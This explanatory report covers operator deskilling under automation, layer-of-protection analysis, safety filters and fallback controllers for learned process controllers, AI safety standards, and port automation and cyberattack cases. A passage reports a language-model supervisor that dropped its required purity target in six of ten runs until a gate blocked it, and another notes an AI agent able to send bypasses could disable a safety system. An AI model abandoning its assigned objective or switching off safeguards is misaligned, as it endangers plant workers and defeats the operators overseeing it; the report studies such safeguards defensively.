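The pilots and students worked with conventional automation or simulated plants. The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious areas on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards.

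The patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Detection was still lower after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that other differences between the patients may remain, and that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. A change over a few months could also have a seasonal cause.

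Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for the drop. In the later period, the doctors did 648 of the 1,382 examinations in the data without AI, so they were still getting plenty of practice. If AI did cause the drop, it probably changed how carefully they searched, which extra practice might not fix.

Later results are more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The margin of error extends down to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a substantial loss.

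In Japan, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopy rooms with and without AI over three years in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, and found that detection without AI didn't decline. A letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found more large adenomas and cancers in the examinations without AI. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths, which would be a problem with using the AI rather than a loss of skill.

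The colonoscopy evidence is therefore mixed, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Colonoscopy is also quite different from control-room work, because the AI helps doctors look for polyps, while a closed-loop controller makes the adjustments itself and leaves the operator with no manual practice.

### Why operators have no ready-made decay rate

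The 6.5-month figure from the meta-analysis is for an average movement skill that people rarely use. The meta-analysis was not designed to measure diagnosis, which is often a board operator's hardest task, so the figure is not enough on its own to justify scheduling a refresher twice a year.

Operators also use some skills much more than others. In the earlier example of 32 cranes and three desks, each remote crane operator handles about 32 exceptions an hour. They get constant practice at routine recoveries but almost none at restarting the yard after a network failure.

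Even if a rate of skill loss in standard deviations is correct, a plant can't convert it to minutes without testing how much its own operators' times vary. In the earlier overflow example, the standard deviation of the diagnosis time was five minutes, so a loss of one standard deviation would add five minutes. At a plant where the standard deviation is one minute, the same loss would add one minute.

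Years of service don't reliably show whether an operator is ready for a rare upset either. When the Toledo refinery lost control of its crude tower in 2022, one board operator had been working alone at the console for less than a month, and another had six years' experience. Six years at a console can include thousands of hours of routine operation but no practice with a particular rare upset.

The refinery required operators to requalify at least every three years. If requalification dates were spread evenly, the average operator would be 18 months past their last one at any given time. A three-year interval may be enough for tasks operators perform every week, but there is almost no research on breaks that long. Of the 493 periods without practice in Tatel's main analysis, only two were longer than two years.

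The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, warned in a 2023 letter that job rotation can dilute expertise. If each of three consoles has two serious upsets a year, shared among four crews, an operator who stays at one console sees an upset there every two years on average, while an operator who rotates equally among all three sees one at any given console every six years. Rotation gives a plant more people who can help at each console, but a company that rotates its operators needs to add practice for rare upsets at each console.

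### Four ways to practise

The costs in this table are rough judgements, because the experiments didn't measure them.

| Method | Cost | Risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled manual running | Some lost efficiency and a lot of attention | An error affects the real process | Occasional performance slows skill loss on average |
| Simulator practice | High to build and keep up to date | Operators learn the simulator's errors | Fewest mistakes in Frank and Kluge's experiments |
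| Refresher drill from memory | Mostly staff time | Operators learn only the familiar faults | Mixed, and weaker than repeated practice |
| Talking through rare faults | Low | Operators feel readier than they are | Reduces mistakes in some tasks |

Manual running is the only method that uses the real plant, with its worn valves and changing weather. But staff can't safely cause a cooling failure for practice, so manual running mainly preserves dexterity and knowledge of normal behaviour. Simulators are better for practising rare faults. Chemical Processing's *Operator Training* reports that companies are using simulators to train newcomers as experienced staff retire.

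A plant with a learned controller may already have a simulator from the controller's training. Engineers would have to add the operator's screens and a range of faults before operators could practice on it. But the controller and the people meant to correct it will then both learn the simulator's mistakes.

Talking through a fault is easy enough to do every week, and even small refreshers, such as watching a video, can help (Ruhr University Bochum, 2022). But talking through a fault is a poor substitute for practice when the next step depends on what the plant does. In Frank and Kluge's temperature-dependent task, the rehearsal group produced an average of 0.6 litres of gas, compared with 160 litres for the group that had taken a test.

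### A schedule for one column

Before the learned controller took over, operators at the ENEOS column adjusted two valves about 96 times a day. If four crews shared the work equally, with one operator each, that was

96 × 365 / 4 = 8,760 rounds of adjustments per operator per year

Suppose each operator now runs the column by hand for four hours a month. Each operator would make 16 adjustments a session and 192 a year, about 2% of the old number. The column would be under manual control for 192 hours a year in total, also about 2% of the time. If the controller saves 4 tonnes of steam an hour, as in the earlier invented example, the practice would reduce the possible saving of about 35,000 tonnes a year by 768 tonnes.

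A reasonable starting schedule for each operator would be:

- four hours of manual running a month, some of it in winter and some in hot weather;
- two hours on the simulator every three months, with four faults the operator doesn't know about in advance;
- ten minutes a month talking through one rare fault with the crew.

The simulator sessions would give each operator 16 faults a year. They should include a stuck gauge, a controller that makes a plausible but wrong move, and some runs with no fault, so that operators don't learn to expect one. During manual running, a second qualified person should be free to help, and the alarms and interlocks should stay in service. The crew should postpone a manual session if another unit is unstable.

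Nobody knows whether 2% of the old practice is enough, so the plant should test the schedule. Every three months, the operators could begin their simulator session with a disturbance of the same size each time, before any warm-up. The first attempt matters most because people relearn quickly once they start. If the level swings further than it did three months earlier, or operators take longer to find the fault, they need more practice. If the results stay steady for a year, the plant could try longer gaps. With only four operators, one bad day could distort the results, so a company with several similar units should combine their data.

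### People who never learned the manual task

The monthly schedule is for people who already know the job. Someone who joins after the controller takes over has no manual skill to preserve, and at 192 adjustments a year would need about 46 years to make as many as an operator once made in a single year.

Casner and colleagues warn that the fairly good hand-flying they found depends on pilots having mastered the skill first, and may not last if airlines cut back that training. Container terminals could face the same problem. HHLA's first remote crane operators had driven cranes from a cab, but later recruits may have operated them only by camera.

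Watching a capable system is probably not enough to learn the job. In Pedersen and colleagues' study, the inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using AI and 39.5% while using it. After they stopped, the rate was 36.3%, which was not significantly better than their starting rate once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors. Some of these doctors did few examinations in the last period, so the study could have missed a modest gain. Still, it gives little support to the hope at Yokkaichi that people will learn new techniques by watching the controller.

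New operators therefore need a block of manual training before they start supervising. Ruhr University Bochum also reports that less experienced employees benefit more from practical exercises than from mental repetition. On a simulator running at four times normal speed, a newcomer could make 128 adjustments in an eight-hour day, or 1,280 in two weeks, about as many as an operator used to make in eight weeks. Some sessions should run at normal speed, because waiting to see the effect of an adjustment is part of the skill.

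The newcomer could then run the real column beside an experienced operator, and qualify by holding the level steady and finding unfamiliar faults in time rather than by completing a fixed number of hours. The plant should set this up while it still has operators who ran the column by hand. Once they retire, newcomers may have only the simulator and the written procedures to learn from, and nobody on the crew will know from experience where either is wrong.

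## What protects the plant if the controller errs?

Even a well-practised operator will sometimes miss an alarm or close the wrong valve, so process plants also have safeguards that work without an operator. Engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how much protection these safeguards provide together. In LOPA, a controller, whether learned or conventional, is one of the things that can start an accident.

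### Multiplying the safeguards

LOPA begins with an initiating event, such as a controller wrongly closing a tank's outlet. Engineers estimate how often it happens and multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails:

accident frequency = frequency of initiating event × probability that safeguard 1 fails × probability that safeguard 2 fails × …

Suppose the initiating event happens 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails to deal with the alarm 1 time in 10, and the safety instrumented system (SIS) fails 1 time in 100. The result is

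0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

or one in 10,000 years. If the operators are too busy to respond reliably, the engineers have to take them out of the calculation, and the frequency rises to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

This multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the controller, the alarm and the SIS share one level sensor, and the initiating event is that sensor sticking at a low reading. The controller keeps filling the tank, the alarm stays silent and the SIS doesn't act. Every such fault causes an accident, so the accident frequency is 0.1 a year, 1,000 times the first answer.

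Even a little sharing does a lot of damage. If only one initiating event in 20 comes from a shared sensor, the frequency is

0.005 + 0.095 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0051

which is still 51 times the first answer. Making the SIS ten times more reliable would barely change it.

The starting figure of 0.1 is close to the lowest failure rate a company may claim for an ordinary control system. Under the first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), engineers may not assume fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or 0.088 a year. Experience with a new learned controller can justify only a much higher figure. Even Yokkaichi's four years without a fault don't rule out a true rate of 0.75 faults a year. Few of those faults would be dangerous, but a cautious company might use 0.75 until it had more experience. The two safeguards would then leave 0.00075 accidents a year.

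The SIS's 1 in 100 also needs upkeep. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, gives the usual approximation:

probability of failure = rate of undetected failures × time between tests / 2

If a shut-off valve seizes unnoticed once in 50 years on average, the chance that it will fail when needed is about 1% if it is tested every year and 4% if it is tested every four years. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, describes a refinery whose consultants had assumed a full valve test every six months, although the plant shut down only every four years. Luckily, the refinery had two valves in series and could justify the longer interval.

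### How separate must the SIS be?

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS) in process plants. IEC (2026) sells the 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment. The standard requires the SIS to be separate from the routine control system, but only as far as necessary to keep the SIS's protection intact. Marszal, who has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994, calls this "backpedaling". The two systems may exchange information, and may share a sensor or valve if a control system failure can't disable the protection.

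The rule is stricter for a shared device, like the stuck level sensor, whose failure would both upset the process and disable the safeguard. The 2003 edition allows such a device only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable, and Marszal says companies should prove this numerically.

Designs range from unconnected control and safety systems to a single processor that runs both. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) reports that designs with separate processors on a shared network were becoming more common. One reason it gives for separation is that companies change their control systems far more often than their safety instrumented systems. This probably matters even more for learned controllers, since retraining can change the controller's response to every situation at once. With a combined system, the company would have to revalidate its protection after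 each retraining.

A separate SIS can still be vulnerable to commands from the control system. Marszal notes that control systems routinely send resets to an SIS, along with bypasses that switch a protective function off for maintenance. An AI agent with permission to send a bypass could disable a safeguard even if that safeguard has its own sensors, logic and valves. Plants that connect agents to the distributed control system (DCS) should therefore prevent them from sending bypasses, as Honeywell's default of no access to the safety controller appears to do.

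### When does an operator count as a safeguard?

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) counts a safeguard as an independent protection layer only if it works even when the initiating fault has occurred and the other safeguards have failed. An operator who responds to an alarm can be part of such a layer. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* requires the layer to include the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses. If the company claims that the layer reduces risk by a factor of up to 10, it has to document the alarm, test it and train operators to respond to it more thoroughly than it would for an ordinary alarm. If it claims a factor of more than 10, the alarm and the operator become part of a safety instrumented system (SIS) and have to meet IEC 61511.

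Chambers, who assessed such studies for HSE, sums up the operator's part as "detect – think – do" and says that companies often count only the detecting. He says HSE would refuse any credit if the operator relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm display, uses a valve that belongs to another safeguard, or has other demands on their time.

A strict reading of the last of these would rule out almost every board operator. Marszal reads the standard more leniently in another Kenexis episode. He says an alarm can run through the control system's processor if the alarm has its own sensor and input card. But no more than two elements of an accident sequence may pass through the control system, so if the control system caused the upset, only one safeguard that runs through it can count. A backup processor doesn't change this, because it shares parts and software with the main one.

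Marszal's version is more practical, but it mostly concerns equipment. A separate sensor is little help to an operator who is getting 100 alarms every ten minutes, as at Toledo. A company that follows Marszal's version should also time the operator's response on a simulator during an alarm flood before claiming the factor of 10.

### Three ways to bound a learned controller

Engineers can also restrict what a learned controller does, so that the safeguards have to act less often. One example is the earlier storage tank, which is 12 metres high and has a floor area of 100 square metres. A pump removes 200 cubic metres an hour, and every ten minutes a learned controller sets the inflow between 0 and 300 cubic metres an hour. The level should stay at or below 11 metres.

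The simplest restriction is a fixed action limit. If the engineers cap the inflow at 200, the level can never rise, but the controller can't fill the tank either. If they cap it at 250, the controller can fill the tank but can also eventually overfill it. Fixed limits work best for actions that are dangerous in any condition, such as closing a reactor's cooling valve completely.

A safety filter checks each proposed action against the current state and changes it only if necessary. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that steps in only when an action would take the system out of its safe set, the states from which it can stay safe from then on. A common way to choose the replacement is to find the safe action closest to the proposed one:

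minimise (u − û)², subject to the predicted level staying at or below 11 metres at this step and every later one

Here û is the inflow the controller proposes and u is the inflow the filter sends to the valve. For this tank, the model is

next level = level + (u − 200) / 600

Suppose the level is 10.8 metres, the inflow is 300 and the controller proposes to keep it there. The level after ten minutes would be 10.97 metres, so a filter that looked only one step ahead would agree. But the inlet valve is slow and can reduce the flow by only 50 cubic metres an hour at each step. The lowest possible inflow at the next step would be 250, which would take the level to 11.05. The filter therefore has to check both steps:

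10.8 + (u − 200) / 600 + (u − 250) / 600 ≤ 11

This gives u ≤ 285, so the filter sends 285. The level rises to 10.94 metres and then to exactly 11 as the inflow falls to 235. At the next step the inflow can drop below the outflow.

The filter's answer is only as accurate as its model. If the pump has weakened and removes only 150 cubic metres an hour, the level will peak at about 11.2 metres even though the filter worked as designed. Engineers can allow for this by calculating with the lowest plausible outflow, but the filter will then intervene earlier and keep the tank emptier. A false reading is worse, because if the gauge sticks at 9 metres when the tank is at 10.8, the filter will allow an inflow of 300 every time and the tank will overflow in 72 minutes.

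The third method is a monitor that switches to a simpler controller that engineers have verified, such as a PID loop. The monitor has to switch while the simpler controller can still recover. In this tank, an inflow of 300 can add 0.17 metres before the monitor's next check, and the level then rises another 0.08 metres while the simpler controller closes the valve, so the monitor must switch once the level is above 10.75 metres.

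| Method | What it assumes about the process | What it assumes about the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed action limits | Every permitted action is safe in every condition | Nothing, because the limits ignore the readings |
| Safety filter | The model's errors are smaller than the safety margin, and a safe action is always available | The readings of the present state are correct |
| Monitor and simpler controller | The simpler controller can recover from any state in which the monitor switches | The readings used by the monitor and the simpler controller are correct |

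All three also assume that the valve moves when told to.

If engineers train the controller with its filter switched on, it may never learn to avoid proposing dangerous actions. In the filtered training that *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* describes, the reward depends on the corrected action, so the controller receives no direct penalty for proposing a dangerous one. A problem also arises if engineers build the controller and filter from the same simulator. If the simulator is wrong, the controller will make the mistake and the filter will let it through. Under LOPA, this would count as a shared fault, like a shared sensor. It is safer to regard a filter as a way to make the controller err less often than to count it as another independent layer.

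### What recent tests found

The most informative recent test used a language model rather than reinforcement learning. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) simulated a 40-stage distillation column. Every five minutes, the language model proposed purity targets for the top and bottom products, and a conventional predictive controller steered the column toward them. A rule-based gate copied the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with the new targets, and checked nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and valves. If the copy broke a limit, the gate restored the last targets it had accepted.

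The gate prevented the worst results. The language model sometimes stopped pursuing the required purity, and in one set of conditions its worst total error after a 20% rise in feed was 11.5. With the gate, the worst was 0.77, but the predictive controller alone scored about 0.38. In general, the language model was much better than the predictive controller at reaching new targets in unusual operating conditions, but about ten times worse at rejecting disturbances. The gate therefore reduced the harm from a poor choice of controller, but leaving disturbances to the predictive controller would have worked better. Adding one line to the language model's instructions also kept it from dropping the purity target, which it had done in six of ten runs.

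Most of the gate's interventions came from how the limits were set. In a larger batch of tests, it intervened 590 times, and in 534 of these the purity target lay exactly on a safety limit, so the smallest deviation counted as a violation. The gate also corrected 318 harmful proposals, so if these are among the 590, many of the 534 must have been harmful too. Even so, placing the target on the limit made the column impossible to run in one set of conditions where the language model had behaved well. Engineers need to leave a margin between the operating target and the safety limit.

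The gate also had a perfect model and perfect knowledge of the current state, because it copied the simulated column itself. No real plant can offer this, so Rosenthal's results are close to a best case for this kind of gate. Repeating the test with a slightly wrong model and a drifting sensor would show how much of the benefit remains.

Work on reinforcement learning is less advanced on this point. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that keeping within constraints remains difficult. It has the learning program improve an operating recipe instead of choosing each action freely, so that operators can interpret the resulting strategy. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) concludes that industry will need to combine reinforcement learning with established control theory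 to get performance guarantees.

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, trains the filter too. The reward penalises breaking limits and the squared change to the proposed action, and it includes a bonus for leaving the action almost unchanged. Training the filter avoids solving a model-based optimisation at every step. But a penalty only discourages violations, and with badly chosen weights the filter could allow a small violation to avoid a large correction. Engineers would have to verify the trained filter before relying on it.

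### ENEOS's rule

Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials described the principle behind the Yokkaichi controller in one sentence: "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", as Control Global reports. The rule is sensible, but it would also allow an arrangement in which the only other barrier shares the controller's sensor. LOPA leads to a stricter rule, in which a learned controller gets no credit as a barrier against its own errors. It also limits how much the other safeguards count for. Suppose the action limits, the alarms and the interlocks at a plant like Yokkaichi all ran through the DCS. An engineer who gave each a factor of 10, along with an SIS that fails 1 time in 100, would calculate

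0.75 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0000075 accidents a year

If the controller is part of the DCS, IEC 61511 allows only one of the three to count, so the correct figure would be 0.00075, 100 times higher. Sakura's account doesn't say which of the column's safeguards have their own sensors, so the real figure could be lower or higher.

### A truck that must not hit anyone

The same reasoning applies to driverless terminal trucks, although this is an inference from process safety and not a finding about ports. Suppose a truck travels at 5 metres a second, its protective system takes half a second to react, and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. Then

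stopping distance = 5 × 0.5 + 5² / (2 × 2) = 8.75 metres

On a dry surface, a scanner that reliably detects a person 10 metres away would be enough for the truck to stop in time. On a wet surface that halves the braking force, the truck needs 15 metres, and it would have to travel at no more than 4 metres a second to stop within 10. The guarantee that it will stop in time therefore depends on a model of the brakes and on the scanner's range in rain.

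Protection also depends on what the scanner shares with the driving software. If one trained network both steers the truck and triggers the emergency brake, and it fails to recognise someone lying on the ground, the truck will neither steer away nor brake. A separate scanner that triggers the brake for any solid object in the truck's path doesn't have to recognise a person. Outsiders know too little about the software in the trucks at Felixstowe and Hong Kong to judge how independent their braking is.

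A truck can usually stop safely, so automatic protection is easier to justify for trucks than for a refinery. One exception is a truck under a moving crane. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends that companies define approved exit states for autonomous robots in advance. For a truck, that might mean leaving the crane's lane before stopping.

### Standards for AI in safety systems

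The main international guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, which Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces. It classifies AI by how it affects safety:

- level A: the AI is part of a working safety system;
- level B: engineers use the AI only to develop the safety system;
- level C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act;
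- level D: the AI can't affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour.

A learned controller that runs a distillation column seems to belong at level C, since its mistakes can make the SIS act more often. At levels A to C, all training must finish before the system goes into use, and the AI may keep learning in operation only at level D. A company that wanted its controller to keep learning from the plant would therefore have to show that nothing it learned could affect safety.

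The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, and class II needs additional methods. According to the report, class III has no known adequate methods except at level D. The report's suggested designs include switching mechanisms and supervision that keeps a system within limits, the same methods as in the tank example.

A successor with firmer requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists among its subjects the use of conventional safety functions to protect a system that uses AI. A plant with a learned controller needs this arrangement. Comments on the draft of TS 22440's third part, which gives examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

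The next edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, will refer to this work. The draft in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I software, and covers class II software when used together with TS 22440. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. Until then, a conventional SIS around a learned controller is much easier to justify than a learned program inside the SIS, because existing standards cover the conventional SIS.

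### When protection causes the harm

Automatic protection sometimes shuts a plant down when there is no danger. Designers can reduce these false trips by using more sensors. In one example, each sensor fails to detect a danger 1 time in 100, gives a false signal once every ten years, and takes three days to repair.

| Sensors that must signal danger | Chance of missing a real danger | False trips a year |
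|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1% | 0.1 |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 0.2 |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | about 0.0005 |

Two-out-of-three voting is the best compromise, but these figures assume that faults are independent. Marszal points out that connections to the same vessel can plug at the same time, even if each sensor has its own connection.

False trips endanger people as well as losing money, because shutdowns and restarts are dangerous. The Texas City explosion happened during a start-up. Suppose an interlock cuts the frequency of a serious accident from 0.001 to 0.0001 a year, and each unnecessary shutdown and restart has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an equally serious one. The interlock then does more harm than good if it causes more than 0.9 false trips a year. It would be well worth having with any of the arrangements in the table. The interlock BP left out at Toledo would probably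 also have been well worth having.

A milder automatic response can avoid some shutdowns. Marszal describes a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst, but putting out the flame means a long restart. Some companies have the control system first turn the flame down to a minimum and delay the full shutdown. This works because the tubes usually take many minutes or longer to fail. It would not work for a reaction that runs away in seconds. A learned controller could similarly switch to PID control before any shutdown.

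Operators can also prevent false trips. Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, argues that companies are too reluctant to rely on people, who can recognise a false alarm that would make an automatic system shut the plant down. The argument holds when operators have time and an independent way to check the reading. When they have neither, the company needs an automatic trip, but it shouldn't assume the SIS will always work. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* calls for detailed inspection wherever an SIS is the only means of reducing a risk.

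The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 already required engineers to specify the highest acceptable rate of false trips and to look for states that are safe individually but dangerous in combination. Its example is several units releasing gas to one flare at the same time. Learned controllers could make such simultaneous releases more likely if a company runs the same software on many units, because one bad update could upset all of them in the same hour. Before installing such software, engineers should check that the flare can handle all those units tripping together.

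## Can a terminal or a plant return to manual operation?

Automatic protection can stop a driverless truck or shut down a distillation column, but somebody then has to get it working again, perhaps without its usual controller. Auckland's container port gave up on driverless vehicles in 2022 and went back to manual driving, although converting all the vehicles took three years. Some other terminals came to a halt even though people were driving their equipment, because a cyberattack had cut off the records of where each container was.

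### Four fallback modes

A fallback mode is how a system runs, or stops, when its normal controller is unavailable or untrusted. A site can use several in turn, for example by stopping every crane and then driving a few by joystick.

| Fallback mode | Staff | Equipment | Data | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop safely | Someone with authority to order the stop, and people to check the equipment | Brakes and valves that work without the controller | The safe state for each machine or unit | Stopping and restarting |
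| Run at reduced capacity | Enough people to watch whatever is still running | Machines or units that can run slowly or separately | Which equipment is sound, and the lowest safe rate | Choosing what to keep running |
| Hand over to simpler automation | An operator who can check the handover | PID loops or fixed routes that still suit the equipment | Present valve positions, set points or container positions | Switching over in calm conditions |
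| Work by hand | Qualified people for every shift | Cabs, joysticks or hand valves, with lighting and access | Container lists, or working gauges and written procedures | Regular manual work |

A board operator who runs a column "by hand" usually sends each valve position through the distributed control system (DCS), and a remote crane operator with a joystick needs the terminal's network. If either fails, only people beside the equipment can operate it. A company that lists manual operation as its fallback for every fault may have no fallback for these two failures.

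### Driverless carriers in a working port

In 2016 the council-owned Ports of Auckland decided to automate part of its Fergusson terminal. It ordered 27 driverless straddle carriers, tall wheeled machines that lift a container and carry it between their legs. People would still drive carriers under the quay cranes, while the driverless ones stacked containers and loaded trucks. The port expected its annual capacity to rise from 900,000 TEU (20-foot container equivalents) to at least 1.6 million. None of the accounts describes the carriers' software as learned, so any lesson for learned controllers is an inference.

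Companies usually automate terminals on new or closed sites, but Auckland had no spare land. The port estimated that digging trenches and laying cables reduced the terminal's capacity by about 20% in 2018. The mixed fleet went into service in June 2020 and had served 26 ships by September, according to Container Management's *Ports of Auckland goes live with Konecranes automation project* (2020).

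*Lessons in Failure* (Haworth and Smith, 2023) reports that the port then took the driverless carriers out of service in early November 2020 for an urgent software fix, and describes two later accidents. Later that month, one carrier failed to make a turn, toppled over a concrete barrier and hit a container. On 17 June 2021, another lost control because of a software fault and knocked the container it was carrying into others. Nobody was hurt, but each carrier weighs 70 tonnes empty and travels at about 22 kilometres an hour, according to Freight News' *Voice of the workers scuppers port's automation plans*.

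The port suspended the driverless carriers after the June collision. It expanded the manual yard, kept a smaller area for testing and aimed to start automated operations in March 2022, but a new board cancelled the project in June 2022. Two outside assessments had found that the system needed a lot more time and money, but how much was still unclear after both, according to ChannelLife's *Ports of Auckland ends automation project and loses $65m*.

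The port wrote off about NZ$65 million, mostly for software and guidance systems. Newstalk ZB's *$65m write-off* reports that some people in the industry put the cost of the project and related works at NZ$400 million, but that the new chief executive, Roger Gray, dismissed this estimate. The related works included cranes and paving that the port could still use.

### Who was to blame?

Auckland's mayor asked for a review of the project, and the port's new board commissioned it from Mark Binns, an infrastructure expert. The board had just cancelled the project, so it had an interest in a review that supported its decision. Binns blamed the former board and managers. According to the NZ Herald, he found that the contract didn't adequately guarantee the software's performance and left the port with the risk that the software wouldn't work with the port's systems. In The Maritime Executive's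 *Review Finds Missteps in Failed Auckland Terminal Automation Project* (2022), he calls the missing analysis of IT risks the most significant flaw in the business case. Binns also found that the company had made the acceptance tests easier to pass, and he couldn't establish why.

In Newsroom's *Ousted Ports of Auckland boss hits back ahead of court hearing*, Tony Gibson, the chief executive until 2021, rejected the findings. He objected that Binns hadn't interviewed the software supplier, whose systems worked at a major port in Israel. He also said that the project leader had briefed every board meeting, and that nobody in the industry offers the guarantees Binns wanted, because performance depends on the operators. The former chair, Liz Coutts, hired lawyers to challenge the findings as "predetermined".

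Both had reputations to defend. The former chief executive also faced charges over the death of a stevedore in 2020, a death the driverless carriers didn't cause. A court found him guilty in 2024, and the High Court upheld the verdict in April 2026, according to Maritime NZ's *High Court dismisses Tony Gibson appeal* (2026).

The dockers' section of the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a global federation of transport unions, commissioned Haworth and Smith's history. The federation had supported the Maritime Union of New Zealand, which opposed the automation project from the start, in an earlier dispute with the port. Haworth and Smith argue that the driverless carriers were slow and unreliable, and that managers pushed the drivers in the manual yard to make up the difference. From 2020 to 2022, the automated yard usually ran below 50% of its capacity, while the manual yard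 ran near or above 100%.

Some of their other figures are less convincing. They calculate that the automated yard, which covers about a third of the terminal, handled less than 10% of the port's containers in its first nine months. They divide 50,000 containers by a total of 650,000, but that total may be in TEU, since it is close to the port's TEU count. If the average container is 1.5 TEU, the yard's share was about 12%, still far below a third.

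They also blame automation for a fall in the number of containers each quay crane moved per hour, from 35.6 in 2018 to 24.6 in 2021. But the rate had already dropped to 30.8 by June 2020, before the driverless carriers had done much work. The construction probably explains more of that early fall than the software. The pandemic may have contributed to the later fall, although Haworth and Smith note that other New Zealand ports did not have problems on the same scale.

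The changes to the acceptance tests are the most worrying finding, because those tests were the port's best chance to discover that the software wasn't ready. If the former chief executive is right that no supplier guarantees performance, a port has even more reason to keep its tests strict and its manual yard working.

### Why Auckland could go back

Auckland could move work away from the driverless carriers quickly because people were still driving manual carriers in the same terminal. Its main shortage was workers. Managers had frozen hiring while they waited for automation to replace drivers, and in November 2020 they admitted they were 50 to 80 workers short. The port hired another 60 to 70 people after the cancellation, the NZ Herald reported in 2023.

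The port could also reuse the driverless carriers, because their maker, Konecranes, could fit each one with a cab. Konecranes first converted one in Europe to test the design. Gray put the cost at about NZ$16 million, or NZ$590,000 a carrier, while five new carriers of the same stacking height cost about NZ$1.6 million each. Drivers were operating all 27 converted carriers by June 2025, as Crisp (2025) reports in *Port of Auckland beats expectations*. The port handled 883,516 TEU that year, its most since 2020.

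Returning to manual operation would have been harder if the port had cancelled automation later. The port had planned to close the terminal for 84 hours when automation went live, according to AJOT's *Ports of Auckland outlines the timetable for completing automation*. During the closure, workers would have removed the old light poles, which only manual operation needed, and rearranged the container stacks for the driverless carriers. If the software had failed a month later, drivers would have had to work at night without those lights. Leaving the poles up for another year might have complicated the new layout, but it would have kept manual operation possible while the port found out whether the automation worked.

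Some terminals could not copy Auckland's conversion. The driverless trucks in Hong Kong, for example, have no cabs, so if their software failed for a month, the terminal would need trucks with cabs and people to drive them.

### When the records disappear

Auckland's drivers could still use the terminal operating system, the software that records where every container is and assigns the work. In several cyberattacks, terminals have lost these systems or shut them down to contain the attack.

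In June 2017 a cyberattack hit 17 terminals run by APM Terminals, part of the shipping group Maersk, according to India Seatrade News. Maersk's chairman said the following January that the group had rebuilt its computer systems in ten days and kept about 80% of its volume moving, with staff working by hand. The 80% figure covers the whole group, including ships already at sea, so the terminals may have done much worse.

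The Japanese port of Nagoya lost its container system on 4 July 2023. MSSP Alert reports that all five of its container terminals depended on that system, and that about 60 people worked to re-enter lost data. For two days, the port couldn't handle containers arriving by trailer, according to MCAC's *Japan's largest port hit with ransomware attack*. Lloyd's List reports in *Japan's largest port Nagoya gradually resumes operation after hacker attack* that ships continued to arrive and leave.

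DP World Australia disconnected its systems from the internet on 10 November 2023 after it detected an intrusion. Its terminals in Melbourne, Sydney, Brisbane and Fremantle could still unload ships, but trucks couldn't collect containers until 13 November. By then about 30,000 containers had built up, and the company took until 20 November to clear them.

In the latest case, South Africa's state-owned port operator, Transnet, found malicious software on 4 December 2026 and took its terminal operating system offline, according to *South Africa port operator declares Force Majeure after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026). Greig says the attack affected five terminals across the country, while *South Africa's ports operator races to restore container terminal operations after cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) places all five in Durban. *Transnet Port Terminals resumes container operations* (Gibson, 2026)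 reports that by 8 December all the container terminals were loading and unloading again and working through four days of backlog.

| Attack | Disruption | Known work by hand | What still moved |
|---|---|---|---|
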